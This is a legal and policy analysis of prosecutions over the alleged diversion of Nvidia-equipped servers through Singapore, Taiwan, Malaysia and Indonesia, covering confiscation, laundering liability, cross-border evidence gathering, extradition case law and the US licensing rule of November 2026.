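After a conviction, the court must order confiscation if the prosecutor applies and shows, on the balance of probabilities, that the offender benefited from crime. Under the Act, the court presumes that property out of proportion to the offender's known income came from crime unless he can explain it. The order is for a sum of money, so the offender can pay it from lawful assets. If he fails to pay an order above S$100,000, he can face up to ten more years in prison.

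When the court values a house, it deducts what the owner still owes on it, so a mortgage on Wei's house would reduce the amount the state could recover. Someone else with an interest in the property can protect that interest by showing that he had no part in the crime, gave fair value and had no reason to be suspicious.

### The buyers of 917 servers

On 13 November 2026, prosecutors charged Shi Bingzhe, a 34-year-old Chinese national, and two companies, Superphi and NJ Global Financial. Shi was a director of Superphi and the chief operating officer of NJ Global. The date comes from CNA's *Fifth person charged in Singapore over alleged fraud conspiracy*, which cites a police statement issued that day. The Business Times' *Man handed 41 charges in relation to Nvidia chips case in Singapore* gives the date as 12 November.

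The police say the companies acquired 917 servers from Aperia International in 41 transactions between May 2024 and February 2025. The servers were worth more than US$100 million (about S$129 million), according to Fakti.bg. Each transaction averaged about 22 servers, worth at least US$2.4 million. Superphi faces six charges and NJ Global 35, apparently one for each transaction. Shi faces all 41 for allegedly consenting to the purchases. The court set his bail at S$300,000 with electronic monitoring. The case returns to court on 4 January 2027.

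Prosecutors allege that Shi's companies had reasonable grounds to believe that the servers came from Aperia International's fraud. They do not accuse Shi or his companies of lying to a supplier. The best evidence would be a message showing that the buyers knew what Aperia had promised Dell or Super Micro. Without one, prosecutors will have to rely on circumstantial evidence, such as repeated large purchases from a company that was supposedly buying servers for its own use. The defence can answer that companies often resell computer equipment and that customers seldom ask what the seller promised the manufacturer.

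### Why the servers count as benefits

The criminal benefits in a laundering charge can be goods as well as money. The leading guidance is in *Public Prosecutor v Gumede Sthembiso Joel* (2024), a High Court case about rhinoceros horns.

Gumede flew from South Africa to Singapore with 20 pieces of horn for a trafficker named Jaycee, who had already sold them to someone else. Prosecutors charged Gumede with helping Jaycee control the benefits of Jaycee's crime, which they said were the horns. The High Court upheld Gumede's acquittal, holding that a benefit must be an advantage, profit or gain that the first offender obtained as a result of his crime. Jaycee had taken the horns back only to export them for their new owner, so they were the goods being illegally exported and not a gain to him.

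The judge contrasted this with a director who misappropriates his company's property and gives it to a friend for safekeeping. That property is both the subject of the crime and the director's gain from it. If Aperia obtained servers by lying to Dell, those servers are much more like the misappropriated property than like the horns.

Servers that an owner exports without a permit are more like the horns, because he had them before he committed the offence. His benefit is therefore more likely to be the price his customer paid. This makes fraud a more useful predicate offence than illegal export in one respect, since with fraud prosecutors can trace the hardware as well as the money.

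The defence could argue that Aperia's only benefit was the profit on resale, because it paid what the servers were worth. The prosecutor's reply seems stronger. Aperia allegedly obtained goods that the suppliers would not otherwise have sold to it, and could then sell them to customers who might have had trouble buying them directly.

But that reply requires proof that the lie led to the sale. Section 424B does not, so the prosecutor could win the fraud case without that proof and still fail to show that the servers were benefits. He may therefore need evidence from the suppliers in the laundering trial that he would not need in the fraud trial.

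### If the fraud charge fails

Wei's laundering charges would almost certainly fail if the court found no fraud, because he would have had no criminal benefits to launder. Any restraint order would end with the proceedings. He could claim compensation for losses it caused only if investigators or prosecutors had been seriously at fault.

The case against Shi and his companies might survive an acquittal of Aperia. Under the Confiscation of Benefits Act, the acquittal would be evidence that Aperia had committed no fraud, but it would not bind the court in a later trial. If Aperia was acquitted because it had told the suppliers the truth, the later buyers would have had little reason to believe that it was committing a crime. If the court acquitted only Lim, because she had not known that the statements were false, Aperia might still have committed fraud through Wei.

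In an appeal involving Jeanette Ang, a businesswoman convicted on five charges under another section of the Act, the Singapore High Court (2011) had to decide whether prosecutors must prove that the money really came from crime. Parliament later changed the law, and since 14 November 2024 prosecutors have not had to prove, as a physical element of a section 54 offence, that the property was in fact the benefit of crime.

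That change took effect partway through the 41 purchases. For purchases after that date, the court could in principle convict the companies even if Aperia had committed no fraud, as long as they had reasonable grounds to believe it had. For the earlier purchases, the defence would argue that the change removed part of the offence and cannot apply to past conduct. Prosecutors might reply that the change only affected a rule of evidence, but the reference to a "physical element" makes that hard to argue.

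A conviction of Aperia would help prosecutors in Shi's trial much more than an acquittal would hurt them. The court would normally have to accept the conviction as conclusive proof of the fraud, even though Shi would have had no chance to question the witnesses against Aperia. It could refuse if an appeal was pending or if accepting the conviction would be unjust. Prosecutors therefore have a good reason to try the Aperia case first.

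### How companies and officers become liable

For laundering, the conduct and state of mind of a director, employee or agent acting within his authority count as the company's own. If a purchasing manager at NJ Global had reasonable grounds to believe that the servers came from fraud, the company did too, even if its directors knew nothing.

Under section 80 of the Confiscation of Benefits Act, an officer is also guilty if the company committed the offence with his consent or connivance, or because of his neglect. The charges against Shi allege consent. Because neglect is enough, a director who ignored where 917 servers came from could also be liable.

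The fraud charges against the Aperia companies work in the opposite direction. There the law attributes the officers' alleged lies to their companies.

Li Ming faces three charges in addition to those for fraud. The fraudulent trading charge concerns how Luxuriate Your Life's whole business was run, and carries up to seven years in prison. It suits a company that exists mainly to obtain servers by deception, but would be a poor fit for an otherwise honest company that lied about one order.

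The charge of helping another company's director neglect his duties carries up to 12 months in prison or a fine of up to S$5,000, and the offender can also be banned from managing companies for up to five years. This charge and the one about access to another company's bank account suggest that prosecutors may believe Li used a company whose official director had little control over it, although the police have not said so.

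### Penalties against profits

Taiwan's fines for export offences are far smaller than the alleged gains. Prosecutors in Keelung say that Flying Tiger's owner and general manager made more than NT$600 million by reselling 74 servers, or about NT$8.1 million per server, UDN reports. The maximum fine under Taiwan's Foreign Trade Act is NT$3 million, less than half the alleged gain on one server. The proposed maximum of NT$10 million would be only slightly more than that gain.

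The Keelung defendants do not face that fine because prosecutors charged them with forgery and breach of trust, but an export prosecution could add such a fine. The table compares the maximum fines in both countries with the sums at stake. It assumes that the benefit in the Singapore companies' case is the full value of the servers.

| Maximum fine | Sum at stake | Fine as a share of the sum |
|---|---|---|
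| Taiwan's export offence: NT$3 million | NT$600 million gain | 0.5% |
| Taiwan's proposed offence: NT$10 million | NT$600 million gain | 1.7% |
| Wei, on the house charge: S$500,000 | S$38 million of alleged benefits | 1.3% |
| Superphi and NJ Global, on all 41 charges: at least S$258 million | S$129 million of servers | 200% |

The companies' maximum fine is so much larger because the law sets it at S$1 million or twice the value of the benefits, whichever is higher, for each charge. It is based on the value of the servers, not the companies' profit from them. If they resold the servers at a 20% margin, the maximum fine would be ten times their profit.

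Confiscation changes the comparison, because the offender loses his gain as well as paying the fine. Suppose a trader cares only about money and expects a gain G if he succeeds. If he is caught, the court takes the gain and adds a fine F. Diversion is profitable on average as long as his chance of being caught is below:

G ÷ (G + F)

Taiwan's legislators have included confiscation of the proceeds in their draft. Even with confiscation, a trader who stood to gain NT$600 million and risked a fine of NT$10 million would profit on average unless his chance of being caught was at least 600 ÷ 610, or about 98%. With a fine of twice the gain, as in Singapore's rule for companies, that threshold would fall to a third.

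Prison matters more to the people involved than these fines do. Prosecutors want three years for Flying Tiger's general manager, and Wei could receive up to 10 years on each laundering charge and 20 on each fraud charge. Few executives would accept years in prison for a share of the profits. But a company cannot be imprisoned, and a fine of S$258 million has little effect on a company with no assets. The most valuable frozen asset is Wei's house, and news reports on the November charges mention no seizure from Shi's companies.

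### How much of the trade these cases touch

The Institute for Progress forecast that smuggling would supply about 7% of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027. This is a useful indication of scale, but it is a share of a future total and cannot be compared directly with a number of servers sold in 2024 or 2026.

The cases in Singapore and Taiwan appear to cover a small part of the trade. The 917 servers were worth about 4% of the US$2.5 billion in orders in the American case involving Super Micro. If those servers and the 74 from Keelung had each contained eight advanced GPUs, the total would be 7,928. The United States approved more than 100 times as many chips for Chinese companies, nearly 900,000, in about six months.

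Even 7,928 probably overstates the number of smuggled chips. Singapore's authorities say only that the servers may have contained Nvidia chips, and Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* notes that the investigation there has not found that the hardware reached China.

Nobody can yet measure how far the prosecutions deter other traders. No court has convicted anyone in these cases, so traders do not know what punishment to expect. A fall in smuggling would be hard to attribute to the charges, because the United States began allowing some H200 sales to China in early 2026 and tightened its rules for South-East Asia in November. Smugglers may also change their routes, and Chinese companies can rent computing power abroad instead of importing servers.

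The timing of the Keelung case is discouraging. Singapore announced its first charges in February 2025, and Flying Tiger's general manager allegedly signed the false end-user statement in Taiwan that September.

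## Evidence from abroad and what a foreign request changes

Singapore's police began investigating the cloud company Megaspeed in February 2025, the same month that prosecutors brought the first fraud charges in the Aperia case. By early December 2026, prosecutors had still charged nobody over Megaspeed's servers. Much of the difference is probably due to what the police have to prove. The fraud charges concern what buyers told their suppliers, while the Megaspeed inquiry has to establish whether servers sent to Malaysia were then moved elsewhere, contrary to declarations made in Singapore, which nobody can do from Singapore's records alone.

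### What each charge needs from abroad

| Charge | Evidence likely to be abroad | Does the prosecutor need the chips' final location? |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud on the supplier | The supplier's emails and order forms, and the staff who handled them | No, though it helps to show that the buyer lied |
| False customs declaration | Customs records of the next country; the final customer's order | Usually, if the false answer was about the final destination |
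| Export without a permit | The manufacturer's serial numbers and data sheets; evidence about the buyer | In Taiwan, yes, because the destination decides whether the export is a crime |
| Breach of trust | The parent company's sales rules and approval records | No |
| Forgery | Confirmation from the supposed author | No |
| Money laundering | Evidence of the earlier offence; foreign bank records | No |

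Investigators most often need supplier records from abroad. Singapore's police can order a company in Singapore to hand over documents, and Super Micro has an office there. But its headquarters are in California, where a Singapore order has no force. A Singapore court also cannot do much if a witness in California, such as a compliance officer, ignores its summons.

The chips' final location is the hardest thing to prove. Somebody has to read the serial numbers inside a data centre or find a record of the delivery. If the data centre is in China, the prosecutor would have to ask the Chinese authorities, who have little reason to help prove that restricted chips arrived.

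### Three ways to get it

The quickest method is an informal exchange between police forces or other agencies. An officer can ask a foreign colleague whether a company exists or a container arrived, and use the answer as a lead. The colleague can refuse without giving a reason, and usually can't use an informal request to force a private company to hand anything over. Malaysia's police, for example, report their findings on chip diversion to the trade ministry, which is responsible for passing them to the American authorities, according to Malaysiakini's *Cops probing alleged Nvidia chip diversion since April 2025, says Saifuddin*.

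Mutual legal assistance is slower but can compel people to cooperate. To get a supplier's emails from California, Singapore's Attorney-General would send the US Department of Justice a written request describing the suspected offence and the evidence needed. If the department agreed, an American prosecutor could ask a federal judge to order the supplier to produce the emails, and the supplier could certify them for use in a Singapore court. The process can take months or years, and the department can refuse or delay a request, for instance to protect an American investigation.

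In an end-use check, American officials visit a foreign buyer to see whether the goods are at the location listed in the paperwork. BIS uses the results to decide on licences and to find breaches of American rules. The visit requires the host government's permission, and that government may send its own officers.

A check can establish that a server was in a particular building on one day, but the company can move it the next. Dummy servers can also deceive inspectors, as American prosecutors allege happened in the Super Micro case. A Singapore prosecutor can use the inspectors' report mainly as a lead, unless the United States lets the inspectors testify or releases their records in a form the court can use.

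A domestic case stays domestic when prosecutors use any of these methods. If Singapore asks the United States for emails, Singapore's prosecutors still choose the charge and can drop the case. American prosecutors make those choices when the request comes from the United States, and Singapore then decides only whether its law allows it to help.

### Singapore's account of the Megaspeed investigation

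Singapore's home affairs ministry said on 12 November 2026 that no foreign government had asked the country to investigate Megaspeed, according to The Straits Times' *Police probe into Alice Huang found insufficient evidence of offences* (2026).

On 24 June 2025, four months after the investigation began, BIS carried out an end-use check at Megaspeed. The ministry says Singapore first learned of American interest in the company through this check. The police interviewed its former chief executive, Alice Huang, that day and impounded her passport, because she did not live in Singapore and might not have come back.

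The police needed records from the countries the servers came from and the countries they ended up in. They were particularly interested in Super Micro, which gave them only limited cooperation. On 7 July 2025, the police and the Attorney-General's Chambers asked American officials for help getting the company to cooperate. The police have repeated the request to the Department of Justice and the FBI several times since September 2025, and say they have received little information or assistance about the company.

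The police found insufficient evidence to charge Huang over the company's declarations and returned her passport on 26 February 2026, eight months after taking it. She left the same day. Megaspeed and six other people remain under investigation, and none of the six has been in Singapore since it began.

The ministry's account suggests that American help would have produced a charge, which is plausible but unproven. Super Micro's emails might have shown who made the promises about the servers and whether Huang knew they were false, or they might have shown that someone else handled the orders. Singapore also had a reason to emphasise the missing help, because it was explaining why it had let a suspect leave.

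The ministry did not say whether it had made a formal request for mutual legal assistance. An informal appeal to the FBI cannot compel Super Micro to produce anything. Malaysia's prime minister said in November 2026 that Singapore had made no formal request to his country, so Singapore may have relied on informal channels there as well. If it did the same with the United States, it had not yet used a formal request, its strongest tool for obtaining evidence.

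A stern warning probably would not prevent prosecutors from charging Huang if the records arrived later, because it is neither a conviction nor an acquittal. But they would then have to get her back to Singapore, which has barred her from returning.

### The American account

Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026) reports that the US Commerce and Justice departments published their own timeline four days after Singapore's statement. The table shows the two accounts side by side.

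| Date | Singapore | United States |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | – | The Commerce Department opens an investigation after its monitoring finds suspicious activity |
| February 2025 | Police and customs open their own investigation | – |
| May 2025 | – | Commerce asks Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed |
| June 2025 | Learns of American interest through the check; police interview Huang | BIS agents carry out the check with Singapore officers and interview Huang; Nvidia stops selling to Megaspeed |
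| After June 2025 | Asks repeatedly for help with Super Micro | The Justice Department takes the lead in a criminal investigation |
| February 2026 | Finds insufficient evidence against Huang | – |
| November 2026 | Company and six people still under investigation | Promises to pursue any crime but announces no charges |

The two timelines are compatible, because the American one describes a joint check in June 2025 and Singapore's complaint is mostly about what happened afterwards. According to The Straits Times' *Singapore, US commit to continue discussions on Megaspeed case*, the Justice Department responded to questions about the complaint by referring to its charges against Super Micro's co-founder and two others and declined to comment further, and the FBI did not reply.

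Those charges may explain the silence. American prosecutors had their own case involving Super Micro and a criminal investigation of Megaspeed. Anything they gave Singapore might have reached defence lawyers there before the American cases were ready. Or they may simply have given the requests a low priority.

The American departments also had reasons to defend themselves. The day before their statement, Senator Maria Cantwell accused the Commerce Department of delaying restrictions on Megaspeed despite repeated warnings, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*.

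American investigators had been looking at Megaspeed for longer than Singapore's and had asked Nvidia for its sales records, but by November 2026 they had announced no charges either. A lack of foreign help is therefore probably not the only obstacle. Sales records show what a company bought, but not where the machines are now. Tom's Hardware reports that Megaspeed has hired an American law firm to count its chips. The count could do much to establish where the chips are if investigators can check it against Nvidia's serial numbers.

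In late November, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said his government had requested information but "not all of it was forthcoming", according to The Straits Times. The two governments were still discussing who had ended up using the chips.

### A search at another country's request

Indonesia provides an example of police acting on a foreign request. In early 2026, they searched the office of Megaspeed's local subsidiary because the FBI wanted to trace its Nvidia chips, according to a senior Indonesian official quoted anonymously in The Straits Times' *Indonesian police find empty server racks during raid on Megaspeed subsidiary* (2026). They found server racks that seemed still to be packed, but no GPUs.

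The official also said most of the Nvidia hardware Megaspeed's companies bought had probably gone to Indonesia, and that investigators believed much of it then went to China, possibly by private jet. The Jakarta Post's *The National Police raided Megaspeed Jakarta office in early 2026* (2026) relies on the same official, so it does not independently confirm the account. NDTV's *Months Before Nvidia Row, US Urged Indonesia To Raid Megaspeed Unit* (2026) gives the account some support, citing shipping data that show the subsidiary imported Nvidia hardware, including H100s, between 2024 and 2026.

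The empty racks are suspicious but weak evidence of diversion. Megaspeed also rented space in an industrial estate about 45 kilometres east of Jakarta. The Straits Times refers to a police search there too, but does not make clear which of the two sites held the racks. The official's account also differs from Singapore's, in which the servers went to Malaysia. Both could be true if the servers later moved to Indonesia, but Malaysia's prime minister has said that nothing indicates Megaspeed moved chips out of his country.

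Indonesia's police could search premises that the FBI could not, and the results may help an American prosecution, but nobody has announced a charge in Indonesia. If the evidence leads to a trial in the United States, Indonesia will have carried out a search without deciding what the offence was or whom to charge. Singapore kept control of those decisions, but its investigation has not led to a charge against Megaspeed.

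### What an extradition request sets in motion

Extraditing a person requires much more of a state than handing over documents. Singapore can extradite someone only if it has a treaty or arrangement with the requesting state and the conduct meets the dual criminality requirement, according to a paper from UNAFEI, a United Nations training institute on crime prevention.

The Singapore High Court's *Wong Yuh Lan v Public Prosecutor and other matters* (2012) shows the steps in an extradition case. An American court issued warrants in September 2010 for four people in Singapore, and the United States asked Singapore's law minister to surrender them. A Singapore judge issued local warrants more than a year later, and the police arrested the four in October 2011. In February 2012 the judge ordered them held for extradition, after finding that the evidence would have justified a trial if the conduct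 had happened in Singapore. They then challenged their detention in the High Court, which ruled that August. The minister makes the final decision on surrender.

The four had never been to the United States. Justice Choo Han Teck held that this did not matter, because people can commit an offence within a country's jurisdiction without setting foot there. He also held that conspirators who draw someone into a plot by email can commit the offence where that person receives the email. A trader who has dealt with an American supplier only from his desk in Singapore could therefore face extradition.

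Courts test dual criminality in two ways. Under the ingredients test, they compare the legal elements of the two offences. If the foreign offence requires A, B and C, and the local one also requires D, the test is not met even if the evidence proves D. Under the conduct test, they ask whether what the person allegedly did would have been a crime at home. Choo adopted the conduct test, partly because countries rarely define crimes identically and a local judge should not have to rule on the details of foreign law.

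The conduct test suits chip cases better than the ingredients test. An American charge of exporting without a licence need not allege a lie, but a Singapore fraud charge must. An American request on that charge would probably fail the ingredients test because of this difference, but under the conduct test the court can consider a false end-user statement among the facts.

### Components for Iran, antennae for Hong Kong

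The four people in *Wong Yuh Lan* faced two accusations, and the court reached opposite results on them. Wong Yuh Lan and Lim Yong Nam had allegedly helped send 6,000 radio modules from a company in Minnesota through Singapore to Iran. When the supplier asked who the end user was, Wong, a secretary at a trading company, replied that it was "a local customer in Singapore". The order then passed through a chain of Singapore companies, and an end-user form listed a telecommunications project as the modules' intended use. American investigators alleged that some of the modules were found in roadside bombs in Iraq.

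Singapore's prosecutors, acting on the American request, argued that this amounted to a conspiracy to cheat. Choo thought that description too broad. He saw the accusation as one of breaking the American ban on trade with Iran, with the false statements only a means to that end. Singapore had no such general ban and restricted only certain goods, in line with United Nations sanctions. The American papers did not identify the modules as controlled goods.

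He tested the point by supposing that the same conduct had taken place in Singapore. If someone had lied to Singapore's authorities about uncontrolled goods going to Iran, the lie would have made no difference, because the authorities would have let the goods leave anyway. He wrote that treating the conduct as criminal would mean "the enforcement of another country's trade policies which differed from ours", and he released Wong and Lim.

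The other two, Lim Kow Seng and Benson Hia, had allegedly conspired to buy 55 antennae on the American list of military goods for US$81,950. An American middleman changed the specifications so that the manufacturer would not recognise the order, and one shipping document valued the goods at US$40. The antennae went to Hong Kong without a licence. Singapore also required licences to export military goods, so the same conspiracy there would have been a crime, and Choo refused to release the two men.

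They tried to take the case further, but the Singapore Court of Appeal held in *Hia Soo Gan Benson v Public Prosecutor and other matters* (2013) that they had no right of appeal, and it refused to consider their questions of law. Choo's ruling on dual criminality is therefore the decision of a single judge, and a later High Court judge could depart from it.

When Choo considered whether the modules case involved cheating, he asked whether the government had been deceived into doing something, but not whether the supplier had been deceived into selling. That omission matters for servers, because the supplier is the victim in Singapore's present fraud cases. Choo's caution is still understandable, because almost every breach of a foreign trade ban involves some misleading paperwork. If courts always treated that paperwork as fraud, dual criminality would give little protection to people whose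 trade was lawful at home.

A transit state can refuse to surrender a suspect, but its refusal does not bind other countries. After Lim Yong Nam was released, Indonesia detained him in 2014 and extradited him to the United States in 2016. He pleaded guilty, and an American judge sentenced him to 40 months in prison.

### Meng Wanzhou and the risk to a bank

Canada's best-known dual criminality case, *United States v. Meng* (2020), also involved Iran and American sanctions, but the decision depended on a lie to a bank. Justice Heather Holmes of the Supreme Court of British Columbia considered an American request to extradite Meng, the chief financial officer of the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei.

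News reports in 2012 and 2013 linked Huawei to Skycom, a company that had offered American computer equipment to an Iranian customer. The reports worried HSBC, one of Huawei's banks, which had recently paid well over a billion dollars to settle earlier breaches of American sanctions and had promised not to commit more. In August 2013, Meng allegedly told an HSBC executive in Hong Kong that Huawei had sold its shares in Skycom and had only a normal business relationship with it. American prosecutors alleged that Huawei still controlled Skycom.

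Meng argued that this could not be fraud in Canada, which had repealed most of its own sanctions against Iran. A Canadian bank would have faced no penalty for serving such a customer. Under Canadian law, fraud requires a dishonest act that causes a loss or a risk of loss, and she argued that without sanctions there was no risk.

One of the two answers Canada's Attorney General gave was that the lie put HSBC at risk simply by keeping it from making an informed decision about its customer. Holmes rejected this because a lie is not fraud in Canada unless it creates a real risk of loss, and the only risk she could find in the American evidence came from the sanctions.

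The other answer was that the court could consider the sanctions as background. Holmes accepted this and dismissed Meng's application. Lim (2020), in *Canadian Judge Dismisses Meng Wanzhou’s Application to End Extradition Hearings*, notes Holmes's view that fraud law takes in all the relevant facts, including foreign laws that give some of those facts their meaning. The court still applied Canadian law to decide whether the conduct was fraud, but used American law to understand why the lie could hurt the bank.

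One objection is that Canada was helping to enforce sanctions it had rejected. Gary Botting, an extradition lawyer in Vancouver, called the result a "hybrid" form of dual criminality that imports only some elements from abroad, according to Darpan Magazine. Holmes saw that her approach could go too far, for example if a fraud charge rested on a foreign country's slavery laws. She answered that economic sanctions are not fundamentally contrary to Canadian values in the way slavery laws would be, as WorldECR's *Meng loses first hurdle of extradition case on ‘double-criminality’ argument* (2020) reports. Canada's justice minister must also refuse any surrender that would be "unjust or oppressive", according to National Magazine's *Extradition ruling almost certain to be challenged*.

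Holmes never decided whether to commit Meng for extradition. Meng reached an agreement with American prosecutors in September 2021 and returned to China.

### How the two approaches would treat a server

Suppose the United States asked Singapore to extradite a trader who had told Dell he would use a server himself and then sent it to China. Dell is in much the same position as HSBC, because a false answer about the customer exposes it to American penalties. Under Holmes's approach, the court could treat the American controls as the reason the lie put Dell at risk, and find that the conduct was fraud.

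Under Choo's approach, the result would depend heavily on how American prosecutors described the case. If they accused the trader of breaking US export rules, a Singapore court might release him unless the server was also on Singapore's control list. If they accused him of obtaining the server from Dell by deception, the request would have a better chance, because the extradition treaty between the two countries covers obtaining goods by false pretences.

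Singapore's new fraud offence, section 424B, helps the American side because it does not require the lie to have made anyone do anything. In 2012, Choo rejected the cheating theory partly because that effect was missing. But he also held that false statements were not the true object of the plan, and a defence lawyer could still make that argument.

The date a control took effect could also matter. Choo disregarded a permit rule for exports to Iran that Singapore had introduced after the modules left. On that reasoning, adding AI chips to Singapore's control list now would not help the United States extradite someone over a shipment from 2024. In Meng's case, by contrast, both sides used the law as it stood when Canada's minister authorised the proceedings in 2019.

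### When both states want the same defendant

The country holding the defendant normally decides which country prosecutes first. Singapore could try a server trader for fraud, make him serve any sentence and only then consider an American request. The 1931 treaty that governs extradition between the two countries postpones surrender while a person is on trial or serving a sentence for a different offence. Singapore could also drop its own charges and surrender him, which might make sense if most of the witnesses were American.

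The treaty also bars Singapore from surrendering someone whom it has already tried and either acquitted or punished for the offence in the request. Combined with Choo's ruling, this would make it considerably harder for American prosecutors to extradite a trader whom Singapore had already convicted. He could answer a charge of defrauding Dell by saying that Singapore had already tried him for it, and a charge of breaking export rules by saying that Singapore had no such offence, though he might lose either argument.

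Protection against being tried twice largely does not apply between countries. In *Gamble v. United States* (2019), the US Supreme Court upheld the rule that two governments with separate authority can each prosecute the same conduct, because each is punishing a breach of its own law. The case concerned Alabama and the federal government, but the Court's reasoning also covers foreign countries. An acquittal in Singapore would therefore not prevent an American trial if the defendant later travelled to the United States, or to a third country willing to extradite him.

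Sharing evidence can help both prosecutions, but it can also damage them. In *United States v. Allen* (2017), a federal appeals court threw out the LIBOR-related convictions of two bankers because British regulators had compelled them to testify and a key prosecution witness had read their testimony. The court held that American prosecutors could not use compelled testimony in this way, even if a foreign government had obtained it lawfully. Police in a transit state should therefore keep compelled statements separate from the documents they send to Washington, so that interviews conducted for the domestic case do not jeopardize the American one.

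Prosecutors also need to agree early on which witnesses will testify where. If an employee testifies in both trials, defence lawyers in each can use any differences between the two accounts to challenge the testimony. A suspect who pleads guilty in one country and agrees to cooperate may be willing to testify in the other, but probably only if he knows he will not face charges there.

### What waiting gains and costs

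A state that waits for a foreign request saves money and takes fewer risks. The request should explain the suspected crime and may include supplier records that local police could not get on their own. Waiting can also keep police from impounding a foreigner's passport for eight months and then finding that they cannot charge her.

But the request may come late or not at all. The United States had been investigating Megaspeed since 2024 but, by Singapore's account, gave no sign of it until June 2025. Malaysia said it had received no formal American request as of mid-November 2026. In the meantime, suspects can leave, companies can close and servers can move. The subsidiary had been importing Nvidia hardware since 2024 when Indonesian police searched its office in early 2026.

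Waiting can also leave a suspect with no trial anywhere. If a Singapore court finds that an American export charge has no local equivalent, it must release him, and by then the local evidence of fraud may be gone. Police who open their own case early can secure the emails, phones and bank records within their reach.

A state that opens a case early can also ask for help early. Singapore could formally request Super Micro's records and continue examining its own suspects while it waits. It would also need to tell the United States which offence it is investigating and which documents would prove it, because American officials can more easily ignore a general appeal for cooperation than a request for specific emails about a particular order.

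## Pressure from Washington and Beijing

Singapore charged the Aperia executives without an American request. But its data centres depend on American chips, and since 19 November 2026 companies there without an American parent have needed a US licence to buy the advanced ones. A government in that position may well prosecute partly to please Washington. That motive would not invalidate the charges, which a court tests against local law, but the possibility is a reason to look closely at claims by Singapore and Malaysia that they do not enforce American controls.

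### A request, a treaty and a threat

The United States can encourage a prosecution without requesting it, through a trade agreement or through its control over chip licences.

| Form of pressure | Example | What Washington wants | What a refusal could cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request in one case | The FBI's interest in Megaspeed, which led Indonesian police to search a subsidiary | Evidence or a suspect | Help with the state's own later cases |
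| Treaty commitment | Taiwan's promise to match American export rules | New laws and regular enforcement | The trade benefits of the agreement |
| Threat of tighter licensing | The American rule of November 2026 | Less diversion, by whatever means | Chips for the whole country |

A request is the most visible form of pressure but probably the easiest to refuse, since it concerns one investigation. Tighter licensing also affects companies that have done nothing wrong, so a government has a strong reason to act before it receives a request. The Straits Times reported that Malaysia's prime minister said his government "will, of course, collaborate", although it had received no formal request about Megaspeed.

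### What Taiwan promised

Taiwan and the United States signed their Agreement on Reciprocal Trade in February 2026. It is mainly a tariff deal, but it also contains export control commitments, which Taiwan's economy ministry listed on 2 November, according to 聯合新聞網. Taiwan is to prevent advanced chips, chipmaking equipment, machine tools and advanced computing products from reaching countries of concern, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. It is also to keep its rules consistent with American ones and punish export control and smuggling violations through administrative and criminal action.

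The ministry also said that Taiwan should control exports for national security, not only to prevent weapons proliferation, and should cover intangible technology as well as goods. The national security commitment matters most for AI servers, because Taiwan now reviews permits mainly for proliferation risk.

The ministry singled out the foreign direct product rule, which the United States uses to control chips made abroad with American technology. Taiwan could match the rule's effect by putting the same chips on its own control list and deciding on permits itself. If it instead punished exporters for lacking an American licence, Taiwanese judges would have to work out what American law required, and Taiwan would be much closer to enforcing another state's controls.

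The economy minister, Kung Ming-hsin, said that "some of our measures on controlled items will correspond to American ones" because of the agreement, in the October interview reported in The Straits Times' *Taiwan to curb AI chip exports to China as part of US trade deal*. Lin, the law professor who spoke at November's legislative hearing, also cited the commitments as a reason to amend the law, according to 呂.

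The agreement can't take effect until the legislature approves it, and neither Kung nor the ministry said in these statements that it was in force. The ministry is preparing its new controls anyway. It cites the agreement as a reason for the controls but the Foreign Trade Act as its authority to impose them, so a trader charged under the new list could not defend himself by arguing that the agreement had no legal effect.

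The agreement also does not explain every Taiwanese case. Prosecutors charged the Keelung defendants six months after the signing, but the coast guard had reportedly come across the servers while investigating drug smuggling.

### What Malaysia promised

Malaysia signed an Agreement on Reciprocal Trade with the United States on 26 October 2025. Its article on export controls commits Malaysia to align with US unilateral controls and to keep Malaysian companies from undermining them. This commitment is hard to reconcile with the trade ministry's statement a year later that Malaysia does not enforce other countries' unilateral controls.

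The ministry could answer that aligning with an American control means adopting a Malaysian rule with a similar effect, while enforcing it means punishing breaches of the American rule. This is a fair legal distinction. Malaysia's chip directive, which copies the American thresholds, was already a Malaysian rule of this kind three months before the signing. But a promise to align with controls that Washington adopts alone still gives Washington considerable influence over future Malaysian rules.

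The agreement takes effect only after both governments confirm they have completed their domestic procedures. Malaysia had not done so by February 2026, when the US Supreme Court struck down the emergency tariffs the deal was meant to soften. The ruling removed much of Malaysia's reason to proceed, although Washington has other tariff powers. The agreement's status has been doubtful since.

A Malaysian prosecutor does not need to settle the question, because a treaty does not create a crime in Malaysia until Parliament passes a law. Even an agreement in force could not extend section 12 of the Strategic Trade Act to servers for ordinary commercial use.

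### The licensing rule of November 2026

The United States applied much stronger pressure on 19 November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, all countries where the bureau considers the risk of diversion higher than normal. Recipients with an American headquarters or parent are exempt if the exporter files monthly reports. Shipments already in transit had 30 days to arrive under the old rules, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026).

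BIS will decide on licence applications case by case. It will consider how effective a country's export controls are and how well that country coordinates with BIS on enforcement, National Law Review reports. A prosecution in Singapore could therefore help an unrelated Singaporean company get a licence, even if no American official had mentioned the defendant.

BIS also wrote that it would watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" of the rule. Consequences could include import restrictions, further licence requirements, a lower status in the American control system, and Entity List designations for the people and companies involved. This is the clearest evidence that a transit state risks penalties as well as American disapproval if it does nothing.

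The rule also covers computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. An exporter needs a licence if it knows chips are going to a data centre that gives companies headquartered in China or certain other places access to more than 12 million TPP. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) calculates that four GB300 racks, the model found in Shanghai, would exceed that amount. Data centres that already rent large amounts of computing power to such companies must obtain a licence by mid-February 2027 to continue.

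The legal basis for restricting remote access is uncertain even in the United States. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had previously advised that providing computing power was not subject to its regulations. The bureau had also supported a bill that would give it authority over remote access, but Congress has not passed it. BIS said in its announcement that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed the writing of the rule, and WilmerHale takes this as a sign of disagreement inside the government.

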